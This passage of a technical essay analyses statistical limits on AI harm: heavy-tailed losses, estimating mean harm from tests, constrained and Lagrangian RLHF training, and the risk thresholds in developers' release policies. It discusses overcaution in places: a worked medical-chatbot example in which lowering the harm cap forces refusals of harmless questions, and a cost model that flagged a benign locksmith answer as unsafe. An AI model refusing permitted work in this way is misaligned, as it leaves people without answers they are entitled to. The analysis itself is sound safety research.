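This condition requires the improvements to add up to at least κ. Quantiles where the candidate is worse contribute zero to the sum, so the candidate can meet the condition even if it is worse at the highest quantiles.

Suppose every answer from the baseline costs $20, while the candidate's answers cost nothing 99% of the time and $10,000 the other 1%. With equal weights, the improvements add up to 0.99 × $20 = $19.80, which satisfies κ = $10. But the average loss rises from $20 to $100, and the tail average at α = 1% rises from $20 to $10,000. The improvements still satisfy κ = $10 if all the weight is on the worst 10%, where they add up to $18, but the tail average at α = 10% rises from $20 to $1,000.

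Chittepu and colleagues' own theorem makes the gap explicit:

candidate's spectral risk = baseline's spectral risk − improvements + worsenings

The spectral risk is certain to fall by κ only if the worsenings are zero. Worsenings reportedly tend to approach zero late in training, but the condition does not require this. Requiring improvements minus worsenings to reach κ would guarantee the reduction, though that is simply a limit on the spectral risk. To guarantee dominance, a developer would have to require zero worsenings.

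If losses cannot be negative, the condition also becomes impossible to meet when the baseline is already so safe that its spectral risk is below κ, because the improvements cannot exceed that risk. Chittepu and colleagues avoid this problem because their cost scores can be negative.

They compared RAD with Safe RLHF, a training method that limits the average cost, using a small language model. The table shows the share of answers that their cost model classified as safe. It also shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged each method's answers less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. The remaining comparisons were ties.

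| Method | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before safety training | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, weight on the worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, weights that rise exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, weight around one quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |

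The versions that emphasise the tail produced more safe answers than Safe RLHF, but the other two produced fewer. The differences on HarmBench were mostly small compared with the variation between the three training runs. The version with its weight on the worst 10% gave less helpful answers than Safe RLHF, as scored by the reward model.

That version had a lower tail average than both Safe RLHF and the original model, so its worst 10% of answers were less harmful on average. Chittepu and colleagues report only this net improvement, so we can't tell whether the worst one answer in 1,000 became more harmful.

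## When the size of harm is heavy-tailed

When losses are heavy-tailed, a new system can multiply the number of disasters while ordinary losses hardly change. The Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, describes this with one number, the tail exponent a:

P(L > x) = x^(−a) for x ≥ 1

The smaller a is, the heavier the tail. If losses are in dollars and a is 2, every use costs at least $1, one in 100 costs more than $10, and one in 10,000 costs more than $100.

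If the tail is heavy enough, some of the quantities used in limits become infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the rule that the average of L^n is finite only if a is greater than n.

| Tail exponent a | Quantiles | Mean and tail average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | Finite | Finite | Finite |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Finite | Finite | Infinite |
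| 1 or below | Finite | Infinite | Infinite |

If the mean loss is infinite, the average of the observed losses keeps growing as more data come in. No system with such losses can meet a limit on expected loss or on the tail average, and a relative limit would compare infinity with infinity. First-order stochastic dominance still works, because it compares only how often each system exceeds a given loss.

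### A baseline and a candidate

Suppose the baseline has a = 2 and the candidate has a = 1.1. A fraction α of losses exceed the quantile α^(−1/a). The mean loss is a / (a − 1), and the tail average is the quantile multiplied by the mean.

| Quantity | Baseline (a = 2) | Candidate (a = 1.1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $1.41 | $1.88 | 1.3 |
| Mean loss | $2 | $11 | 5.5 |
| 99% quantile | $10 | $66 | 6.6 |
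| Tail average at α = 1% | $20 | $724 | 36 |
| Chance of a loss above $1,000 | 1 in a million | 501 in a million | 501 |
| Chance of a loss above $1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 4 million | 251,000 |

Losses above x dollars are x^0.9 times as frequent with the candidate as with the baseline. This ratio grows without limit as x increases, so no single R covers every size of loss. Even R = 1,000 is too low for losses above about $2,150.

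Whether a limit rejects the candidate depends on its form and on the numbers in it.

| Limit | Verdict on the candidate |
|---|---|
| Any additive or multiplicative limit on the harm rate | Passes, because the harm rate is the same |
| Chance of a loss above $1,000 may rise by 0.001 | Passes, with a rise of 0.0005 |
| Chance of a loss above $1,000 may rise 1.5-fold | Fails, with a 501-fold rise |
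| 99% quantile at most $100 | Passes, at $66 |
| 99% quantile at most $20 above the baseline's | Fails, with a rise of $56 |
| Mean loss at most 1.5 times the baseline's | Fails, at 5.5 times |
| Tail average at α = 1% at most $100 | Fails, at $724 |

A KL cap of 1 nat could also let the candidate through, because the KL divergence between the two loss distributions is only 0.22 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that KL caps have this weakness when rewards are heavy-tailed. The Rényi divergence is 1.11 nats at order 2, just over the same cap, and infinite at order 3. The max-divergence is also infinite, so any finite cap on it would reject the candidate.

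### Why tests make heavy tails look safe

These verdicts assume that the developer knows both distributions. In a test, the candidate would usually look much better than it is.

Half of the candidate's mean loss comes from losses above $1,024, which occur once in 2,048 uses. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no such loss. When a test contains none, the measured mean averages about $5.50, half the true value, and the measured tail average is at most about $177, less than a quarter of the true value.

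The baseline doesn't have this problem, because losses above $100 make up only 1% of its mean. The developer would therefore typically measure a rise in the mean of about $3.50, when the true rise is $9. An additive limit that allows the mean loss to rise by at most $5 should reject the candidate, but the candidate would pass in most tests.

Most tests miss the largest losses and underestimate the mean, but the few that contain an enormous loss overestimate it by enough to make the sample mean correct on average. A developer cannot detect an underestimate from an ordinary confidence interval, because the interval is calculated from the spread of the losses in the sample, which is also too small when the largest losses are missing.

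Even a longer test would probably miss the largest losses. A quarter of the candidate's mean comes from losses above $1 million, which occur once in 4 million uses. The service with 10 million weekly conversations would have two or three such losses a week, but a test of 100,000 conversations would have only a 2.5% chance of containing one.

### Median of means

Statisticians have developed estimators that a few extreme values cannot distort. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys them and concentrates on the median of means. To calculate it, the developer splits n losses at random into k equal groups, takes the mean of each group, and uses the median of those means as the estimate.

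If the losses have a standard deviation of σ and k is 8 × ln(1/η), rounded up, then with probability at least 1 − η

error ≤ σ × √(32 × ln(1/η) / n).

The proof starts with Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that the mean of a single group of m losses is within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median of the k group means can be further off than that only if at least half of the group means are, and the chance of this is at most e^(−k/8). With 24 groups, this bound is just under 5%.

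The median of means has a tighter bound than the ordinary sample mean only at high confidence. If we know only that the variance is finite, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the sample mean is within σ/√(nη) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − η. At 95% confidence, that bound is 4.5σ/√n, compared with 9.8σ/√n for the median of means. At 99.99%, the sample mean's bound grows to 100σ/√n, while the bound for the median of means is 17σ/√n.

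Neither bound applies to the Pareto example, because σ is infinite for both the baseline and the candidate. Lugosi and Mendelson give a weaker guarantee for such cases. It requires the average of |L − mean|^(1+s) to be finite for some s between 0 and 1, and the error bound then shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(1+s)). For the candidate, s has to be below 0.1, so halving the error bound takes more than 2,000 times as many conversations, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite.

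The median of means also tends to be too low when losses are as lopsided as the candidate's. With groups of 1,000, most groups contain none of the largest losses, so the median is about $6 instead of $11. Adding more groups of the same size would make the developer more certain of the wrong figure. With groups of 2 million, the estimate would still be about $8.50.

A better estimator would not solve this problem. Dang, Song and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimality in Mean Estimation* that for every distribution with a finite mean, there is another with a different mean that no test can reliably distinguish from it using a sample of a given size. The gap between the two means matches the error of the median-of-means estimator up to a constant factor. No outcome is more than twice as likely under the second distribution as under the first, so a developer can't rule out the second by assuming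 that its tail is no heavier. To do better, the developer has to know something else about the losses, such as that they are symmetric around their mean, which is implausible for losses that are usually small and occasionally huge.

### Capping the severity

Another solution is to count every loss above some amount W as exactly W. The mean and variance are then finite whatever the tail looks like, so ordinary statistical methods work. With W = $1,000, the candidate's mean capped loss is $5.99, and a test of about 4,000 conversations would measure it to within about $1 at 95% confidence.

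The cap leaves $5.01 of damage per conversation uncounted. At 10 million conversations a week, the developer would report $60 million of weekly damage and leave out another $50 million. Under a limit on the capped mean, a $1,000 loss and a $1 billion loss would also count the same.

A cap on the loss itself doesn't have this drawback. If an AI agent makes purchases from an account that never holds more than $1,000, it cannot spend more than that at once. The promise then covers the whole loss from a purchase, as long as the agent has no other way to cause harm.

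Insurance policies cap what the insurer pays, and the customer or the public bears the rest. Because of this cap, the cyber insurance claims studied in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) did not show the full economic damage, and the paper had to estimate the size of each event from its number of victims.

When a is 1 or below, the capped mean depends largely on the choice of cap. At a = 0.7, it is about $208 if W is $1 million and about $1,670 if W is $1 billion. Chen and Wang warn that imposing a bound on such a model can give varying or even misleading results. They recommend methods based on ranked losses instead of averages if an infinite mean is possible.

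A developer could follow this advice by limiting both the capped mean and how often losses exceed the cap. If losses above $1,000 may occur at most once in a million uses, the candidate exceeds that limit by a factor of 501. Certifying a safer system would take 3 million conversations without such a loss. As with any quantile limit, losses above $1,000 could still be of any size.

### Pandemics

Deaths from pandemics are a well-known case of a possibly infinite mean. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of the deaths in their data. If the mean were finite, the largest event's share of total deaths should shrink towards zero as events accumulate, but they found no sign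 of this. They estimate a tail exponent of about 0.62, and the mean is infinite when the exponent is 1 or less.

The mean death toll of a pandemic must be finite, because a pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb agree, but they point out that no recorded pandemic has come close to that bound. Below it, a bounded distribution and an unbounded one look almost identical, so the data behave as if the mean were infinite. The true mean depends on events larger than any in the record.

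To estimate the mean, they stretched the scale of deaths so that the world population of 7.7 billion became infinity, while much smaller numbers hardly moved. They fitted a heavy-tailed distribution on the stretched scale and converted the result back. For pandemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this gave a mean of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. With their exponent, doubling the upper bound on deaths would raise the estimated mean by about 30%. World population is a known bound, but nobody has an equally clear one for the financial damage an AI system could do.

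A more serious objection is that the data may not follow a power law. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the figures and found them compatible with a power-law tail, but also with distributions that are not fat-tailed. The fit relies on only the 25 or so largest epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb report a standard error large enough to allow an exponent above 1, and concede that more data could point to a finite mean, though they consider the variance infinite either way.

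Settling such a question takes a lot of data. The usual method, the Hill estimator, uses only the k largest losses, and its relative error is roughly 1/√k. Distinguishing a = 1.1 from a = 1 at 95% confidence therefore takes about 330 losses from the tail. Chen and Wang suggest treating the largest 1% to 5% of the data as the tail, so a developer would need between 6,600 and 33,000 recorded losses.

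### Cyberattacks and AI

Cyberattacks are closer to the harms that AI systems might cause, and studies of them disagree about whether the mean is finite.

| Study | What it measured | Tail exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) | Victims of identity theft per incident, above 70,000 | 0.7 |
| *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) | Losses in complaints about cybercrime, mostly fraud | 1.24 |
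| Henderson and colleagues | Victims of events that hit several organisations | 0.74 |

The difference matters to anyone who spreads risk over many independent systems. At an exponent of 1.24, replacing one large exposure with 100 small ones makes a very large total loss about a third as likely. At 0.7, the same change makes such a loss about four times as likely. Chen and Wang describe a general result that spreading independent Pareto losses increases the risk at every size of loss when the exponent is 1 or below.

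Henderson and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, or a power law that falls off faster for very large events. They also read their result as reassuring because, by their extrapolation, an event 100 times the size of the largest in 2020–2024 would cost about $200 billion and happen about once in 206 years. But the 206-year estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years and depends on attacks continuing to follow the pattern of those five years.

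That assumption looks doubtful. Barbosa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report*, estimated the largest loss that any firm in a typical country suffers from a cyber incident each year. Between 2017 and 2021, the figure for a median year rose from $58 million to $141 million, or 2.4-fold. The figure for the worst year in ten rose from $536 million to $2.5 billion, or 4.6-fold. As in the Pareto comparison, the increase was larger for rarer events. The median loss per incident over a similar period was about $0.4 million.

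For AI systems, too few losses have been recorded to estimate an exponent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts a 2022 case, in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, with the growing number of wrongful death lawsuits by 2026. This suggests that the worst losses are growing, but a handful of court cases isn't enough to estimate the shape of the distribution. Perrier's theoretical work gives conditions under which random fluctuations near a tipping point in an AI system would produce heavy-tailed damage.

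Some AI systems could plausibly cause losses like those from cyberattacks. If an agent writes code that thousands of companies install, one mistake can reach all of them at once.

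## Training a model under a limit

A developer can check a limit after training or build it into training. Constrained learning takes the second approach. It looks for the model with the lowest task loss, such as the share of ordinary questions it fails to answer, among the models that keep a harm loss within a limit:

minimise E[task loss] subject to E[harm loss] ≤ c

If the harm loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, its average is the harm rate p1, and the limit is an absolute cap on that rate. Training uses only a sample, however, so the model may exceed the cap by a sampling error. When harm is rare, this error can be hundreds of times larger than the cap.

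### The multiplier as a price

Most methods turn the limit into a penalty by combining both losses in one expression, the Lagrangian:

task loss + μ × (harm loss − c)

The weight μ, which is never negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Hold μ fixed and adjust the model to lower the whole expression.
2. Measure the harm loss and add s × (harm loss − c) to μ, where s is a small step size. If the result is negative, set μ to zero.

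The multiplier rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while the model is below it. If the multiplier settles, its value is the extra task loss for each unit by which the developer tightens the limit c.

Suppose a medical chatbot can avoid harmful answers only by refusing more questions. To keep its harm rate at c, it has to refuse a fraction 0.0001/c of harmless questions, so at c = 0.0001 it refuses all of them. Lowering c raises the refused fraction at a rate of 0.0001/c² per unit of c.

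| Cap c | Harmless questions refused | Price μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 20% | 400 |

At a cap of 1 in 1,000, preventing one more harmful answer costs about 100 refusals of harmless questions.

Multipliers can also show where a limit is hard to meet. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) trained a small neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without a limit, about 8% of its predictions changed when they switched the person's gender. They then limited the change for each person separately, which gave each person a multiplier. With these limits, over 99% of predictions on new data stayed the same after the switch. Non-white people, people born outside the United States and married people were overrepresented among the 20% with the largest multipliers.

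### Near-optimal models and ties

Chamon and Ribeiro prove that constrained learning works whenever ordinary learning does. With enough samples and probability at least 1 − η, the model they obtain satisfies

task loss ≤ lowest task loss within the limit + ζ

harm loss ≤ c + ζ.

The number of samples needed grows in proportion to (d + ln(1/η)) / ζ², where d measures how flexible the class of models is. This is the same rate as in ordinary learning. A limit meant to hold for every input is guaranteed only for all but a fraction ζ of inputs.

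This result assumes an exact solution to the constrained problem on the sample, which is rarely possible for neural networks. For the Lagrangian method, Chamon and Ribeiro prove a weaker version in which the task loss may exceed the optimum by an additional amount that more data does not reduce. This amount grows with the multipliers, so stricter limits make it larger.

Alternating updates can also fail to settle on one model when two are tied. Suppose training can produce only two models and the cap on the harm rate is 1%. Model A refuses everything, so its task loss is 1 and its harm rate is zero. Model B has a task loss of zero and a harm rate of 2%. At μ = 50, the Lagrangian is 0.5 for both. Model B has the lower Lagrangian when μ is below 50, and model A does when μ is above 50, so training switches back and forth between them. Choosing between the two models by coin flip for each conversation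 would give an average harm rate of 1%, but a developer who stops training at model B and releases it exceeds the cap by a factor of two.

*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) breaks such ties with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the violation. Training strengthens this penalty over time, and once it is strong enough, model B no longer ties for best. The paper proves that, under assumptions about smoothness, the fixed amount disappears from the task-loss guarantee and the harm loss exceeds the cap by at most ζ. In a test on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the method cut the share of predictions that changed with the defendant's gender from 7.6% to 1.5%, and the multipliers swung less during training. Picking at random among models from an ordinary Lagrangian run did about as well, but the developer would have to store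 and run all of those models.

In *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) keep the ordinary Lagrangian and let the class of models grow with the data. They use kernel methods, which can approximate almost any function. With enough data, their method finds the lowest achievable task loss to any desired accuracy, but the model it returns may still break the limit by a fixed gap, which depends on ties in the problem. If the gap is zero and a further assumption about how training converges holds, the model meets the limit up to a sampling error. In an example they construct, the gap stays at 0.25 however much data is used.

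The theory assumes that some available model stays below the limit c by a margin ξ. Under that assumption, the sum of the multipliers is at most 4M/ξ, where M is the largest possible loss. A harm rate cannot fall below zero, so ξ is at most c. If the limit is one in a million and M is 1, this bound is at least 4 million. The number of samples in the explicit guarantee grows at least with the fourth power of 1/ξ, so making the limit a thousand times stricter can raise that number a trillionfold. Actual training may need far fewer samples, but the proof gives little reassurance for very rare harms.

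### How a ratio becomes a margin

The error ζ is an amount added to the cap, whatever the cap is. For one fixed model and a harm loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives its size after n samples:

ζ = √(ln(1/η) / (2n))

With a million samples and 95% confidence, ζ is about 0.0012. Suppose the baseline harm rate is one in a million and the developer wants a multiplicative limit with R = 1.5. The developer sets c to 1.5 in a million, and the model meets that cap on the sample. The guarantee is then

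p1 ≤ 0.0000015 + 0.0012.

In the service with 10 million conversations a week, the developer meant to permit 15 harms a week, but the guarantee permits about 12,000. The limit was meant to be a ratio, but it has become an additive limit with a margin of 0.0012, more than a thousand times the baseline rate. The developer could instead train with c at the baseline rate and use enough samples to reduce ζ to 0.5 in a million, but by Hoeffding's inequality this takes 6 trillion samples.

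Training makes the error larger, because it picks one model out of many and may pick one that did well on the sample by chance. If it chooses among a million models, ζ rises to 0.0029. For a large neural network, d usually exceeds the number of samples, and the general formula then gives an error above 1.

Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here because it allows for losses that vary as much as possible, as they do when a model causes harm half the time. A rare harm varies much less. Bernstein's inequality takes this into account:

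ζ = √(2 × p1 × ln(1/η) / n) + ln(1/η) / (3n)

The table compares the two errors at 95% confidence for a model with a true harm rate of one in a million.

| Samples | ζ from Hoeffding | ζ from Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,224 in a million | 3.4 in a million |
| 100 million | 122 in a million | 0.25 in a million |
| 10 billion | 12 in a million | 0.025 in a million |

Bernstein's error reaches 0.5 in a million after about 28 million samples. The error as a fraction of p1 depends only on n × p1, the expected number of harms in the sample. A developer can therefore recover a ratio, but only if the sample is large enough to contain dozens of harms, as when comparing two finished models.

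Boero and colleagues use a single ζ that has to cover every model training could return, including those that cause harm half the time, so the smaller error isn't available for all of them at once. To get the smaller error from Bernstein's inequality, the developer can finish training, freeze the model, and test it on fresh data.

### Writing a ratio as an ordinary constraint

The multiplicative limit p1 ≤ R × p0 can be rearranged as

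p1 − R × p0 ≤ 0.

Limiting a candidate model's harm rate to R times the baseline's is an ordinary constraint on an average. For each prompt, the loss is the candidate's harm minus R times the baseline's harm, and the average loss must not exceed zero. If long use has already established the baseline's harm rate, p0, the developer can set a fixed limit of c = R × p0.

The rearrangement is sound only if the baseline stays fixed during training. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) uses a ratio whose baseline changes. Each layer of a network must reduce the expected loss to a set fraction of the previous layer's. Since training adjusts both layers, it could satisfy the ratio by making the earlier layer worse. That may do little harm in a network whose final layer must also perform well, but a safety limit with this flaw would reward a developer for a more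 dangerous baseline.

Both harm rates must also be measured on the same mix of prompts, and the estimate of p0 must be accurate, because R multiplies any error in it. If the baseline caused no harm in the sample, the estimated cap is zero. No model can then have a harm rate below the cap, so the assumption behind the bound on the multipliers fails.

### Batches without a harmful answer

Even with a better inequality, training on rare harms is difficult because a model learns from small batches, most of which contain no harmful answers. With 1,000 answers per batch and a harm rate of one in a million, only about one batch in a thousand contains a harmful answer.

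Reinforcement learning typically estimates how to reduce harm by multiplying each answer's harm loss by the change that would make that answer more or less likely. If every harm loss in a batch is zero, the estimate is also zero, and the update doesn't make the model safer. The multiplier also falls slightly with each such batch. When a harmful answer appears, the measured rate for that batch is 0.001, which is 667 times a cap of 1.5 in a million, and the multiplier jumps. These estimates are correct on average, but they make training erratic.

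One remedy is to train on prompts that provoke failures. If this makes every failure 10,000 times more common, a cap of 1.5% during training corresponds to 1.5 in a million in use. As with importance sampling, this does not hold for kinds of failure that the chosen prompts don't make more common. Another remedy is to replace the yes-or-no harm loss with a graded score, which varies even among harmless answers. The limit then applies to the average score instead of the harm rate.

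### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used both remedies. Their method extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The researchers asked people to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model is trained to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero.

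The rule they wanted was that no answer to any prompt should have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce such a rule, so they replaced it with a cap on the average:

E[cost] ≤ −d

Safe RLHF uses a parameter, d, to control how often the model gives harmful answers. The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds with alternating updates. From the second round on, they also attacked the model and trained it on the prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original.

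A cap on the average cost is much weaker than the rule it replaced, because harmless answers with very low scores can offset harmful ones. If 90% of answers score −1 and 10% score +8, the average is −0.1, so the model meets a cap of zero even though 10% of its answers are harmful. A stricter d can still allow many harmful answers. When harmless answers can score as low as −10, a cap of −5 permits almost half of all answers to be slightly harmful.

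### A test before the model comes out

Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the finished model meets even the average limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

1. Set aside some of the prompts for the test.
2. Train on the rest with a deliberately pessimistic limit. The average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the tolerance.
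3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average cost on the prompts set aside. If it is within the tolerance, return the model. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

Because the model is fixed before step 3, the test has no extra error from choosing among many models. Pessimism in step 2 does not affect the guarantee, but it makes the model more likely to pass.

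In one experiment, a small model was trained 30 times with a permitted failure probability of 10%, and every model returned was safe. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 30 successes put the failure probability below 9.5% with 95% confidence. This barely supports the promised 10%, and the runs also reused data from the same pool. All the models passed the test, so the experiment did not check whether the test stops unsafe models.

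They also compared the two methods at five tolerances, with one run each and 4,000 test prompts. A lower tolerance is stricter.

| Tolerance for the average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF meets it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF meets it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged them less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, a difference close to what chance could produce.

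The confidence limit in step 3 comes from a t-test. This is reasonable for graded scores, but for rare yes-or-no harms it has the same flaw as the bell-curve shortcut, because a test that found no harm would give an upper limit of zero. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids this flaw. But with 4,000 prompts and 90% confidence, its margin of error is 1.7% of the range of possible losses. For a yes-or-no harm, that margin would permit 170,000 harms a week in the service with 10 million conversations.

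### Fixed penalties

Some developers choose a fixed penalty weight in advance instead of using multipliers. In the medical chatbot example, training with a weight of 50 would result in a harm rate of about 1.4 in 1,000, above the cap of 1 in 1,000. A weight of 400 would lower the rate to 1 in 2,000 but cause twice as many refusals as the cap requires. *Position* (2025), a paper on deep learning, argues for constraints over fixed penalties.

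Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a fixed penalty that applies only above the cap:

maximise E[reward] − w × max(E[cost] − d, 0)

Here d is the cap and w is the fixed weight. With this cutoff, a weight of 400 would leave the chatbot exactly at 1 in 1,000, since going lower brings no benefit. If the weight is too low, the model still exceeds the cap. If rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, the best model under this objective exceeds the cap by at most that maximum divided by w, because the penalty for a larger violation would outweigh any possible gain in reward.

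This error is also additive. If rewards go up to 10 and the harm rate may exceed its cap by only 0.5 in a million, the bound requires a weight of 20 million. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight in practice, so the bound does not guarantee that their trained model's error is small.

They also replaced the cost model. In their tests, Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words and rated an answer as unsafe when it told a novelist to call a locksmith. They trained a new one on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. The new cost model, which had also guided their system's training, then judged answers to 120 new jailbreak prompts. It rated 106 of their method's answers safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. Human evaluators compared the two methods on 1,172 prompts and found the new method less harmful in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. Since both the penalty and the cost model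 changed, these comparisons do not show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model writes an answer instead of during training, so the model itself is unchanged.

### Limits that give way

A developer may set limits that no model can meet all at once, or a single limit that reduces performance far more than expected. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon proposed resilient constrained learning for these cases in 2023. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies it to forecasts with a separate error limit for each future time step, where nobody can tell in advance which limits are too strict.

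The method adds a relaxation u to the limit, and training chooses u together with the model:

minimise E[task loss] + h(u) subject to E[harm loss] ≤ c + u

The function h(u) is the penalty for relaxing the limit by u. A common choice is (β/2) × u², where a larger β discourages relaxation more strongly. At the optimum, relaxing the limit slightly further would increase the penalty by as much as it reduces the rest of the objective, so β × u equals the multiplier μ.

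Suppose the medical chatbot has a cap of 1 in 2,000, which requires it to refuse 20% of harmless questions, and β is 200,000. Training would relax the cap to 1 in 1,000, where u is 0.0005 and β × u is 100, the same as the price in the table. The chatbot would then refuse 10% of harmless questions but cause twice as much harm as the original cap allowed.

The relaxation also makes training more stable. The second update now compares the harm loss with c + μ/β, so a large multiplier loosens the limit, which slows the multiplier's growth. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* compares this to weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's parameters small. In that paper, the relaxed limit is a fraction of the previous layer's loss plus u, so it combines a ratio and a margin, as differential privacy does.

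For rare harms, the cost function must be chosen carefully because u is an absolute amount. With β still at 200,000, training would relax the chatbot's cap from one in a million to about 794 in a million. If the cost depended on u/c instead, doubling a strict cap would add the same cost as doubling a loose one. Even then, the method suits limits that express a preference. If a regulator or a safety case requires a particular cap, a model that meets only the relaxed cap fails the requirement.

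### Conservative bandits

The methods so far limit the trained model, but a system that learns while in use can also cause harm while it is learning. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) study a learner that repeatedly chooses between a default option and K alternatives with unknown average rewards. Their example is a company that tests new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

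Let b be the default's average reward and r the fraction of it that the learner may lose. After every round t, the learner's total expected reward must be at least (1 − r) × b × t. Each use of the default yields b when only (1 − r) × b is required, so it adds r × b to a reserve. The learner uses this reserve to try alternatives.

The algorithm picks the option that could plausibly be the best, given the results so far. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the reserve that would remain after trying it. The algorithm tries the option if that estimate is not negative, and otherwise uses the default.

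The reserve required for exploration depends on how noisy the rewards are and how much the options differ. It doesn't shrink just because b is small. Suppose the learner needs a reserve of 100. With b = 0.5 and r = 10%, each use of the default adds 0.05, so 2,000 uses are enough. With b = 0.005, it takes 200,000. Every one of those uses sacrifices the difference between the best option's reward and the default's. The cost of learning safely therefore grows as

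K / (r × b),

apart from a logarithmic factor. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than such a factor in the worst case. When an adversary chooses the rewards, their bound grows with 1/(r × b)² instead, and they leave open whether that is unavoidable. In a simulation with a default reward of 0.5, one alternative at 0.6 and three at 0.4, the learner with r = 10% eventually did nearly as well as one without a limit.

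This rule is very restrictive when the baseline's reward is near zero, but much less so when its harm rate is near zero. If a harmless conversation earns 1 and a harmful one earns 0, a baseline that causes harm once in a million conversations has an average reward of 0.999999. With r = 1%, each conversation with the baseline adds about 0.01 to the reserve, so 100 of them allow one extra harmful conversation.

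Under a multiplicative limit on harm with R = 1.5, each conversation with the baseline adds only (R − 1) × p0, or 0.0000005, to the number of extra harms the learner may cause. It therefore takes 2 million of these conversations before the learner may cause one extra harm.

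## How release policies state their tolerance

A release policy sets the conditions under which a developer makes a finished model available. Few contain a number that an outsider could check. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, partly because companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

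A policy's wording still shows which form of limit the developer has in mind. xAI published a framework with two numerical caps (2025), then replaced it with one that has none (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures harm against a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools and research pace of fixed past years as its baseline. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), calls for a convincing argument that a model does not significantly raise the likelihood of a catastrophe caused by individuals or small teams.

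Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. OpenAI was still using the 2025 thresholds in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

| Policy | What it measures | Form | Baseline | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
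| xAI, December 2025 | Restricted queries answered | Absolute cap | None | Under 1 in 20 |
| xAI, December 2025 | Dishonest answers under pressure | Absolute cap | None | Under 1 in 2 |
| xAI, June 2026 | "Acceptable" risk | Not stated | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Expected harm from misuse | Additive | No generative AI | None |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Likelihood of catastrophe | Relative, but not specified further | Not stated | None |
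| OpenAI, April 2025 | Help for novices with biological or chemical weapons | Relative, but not specified further | Tools of 2021 | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Speed of AI research | Multiplicative | Pace of 2024 | 5 |

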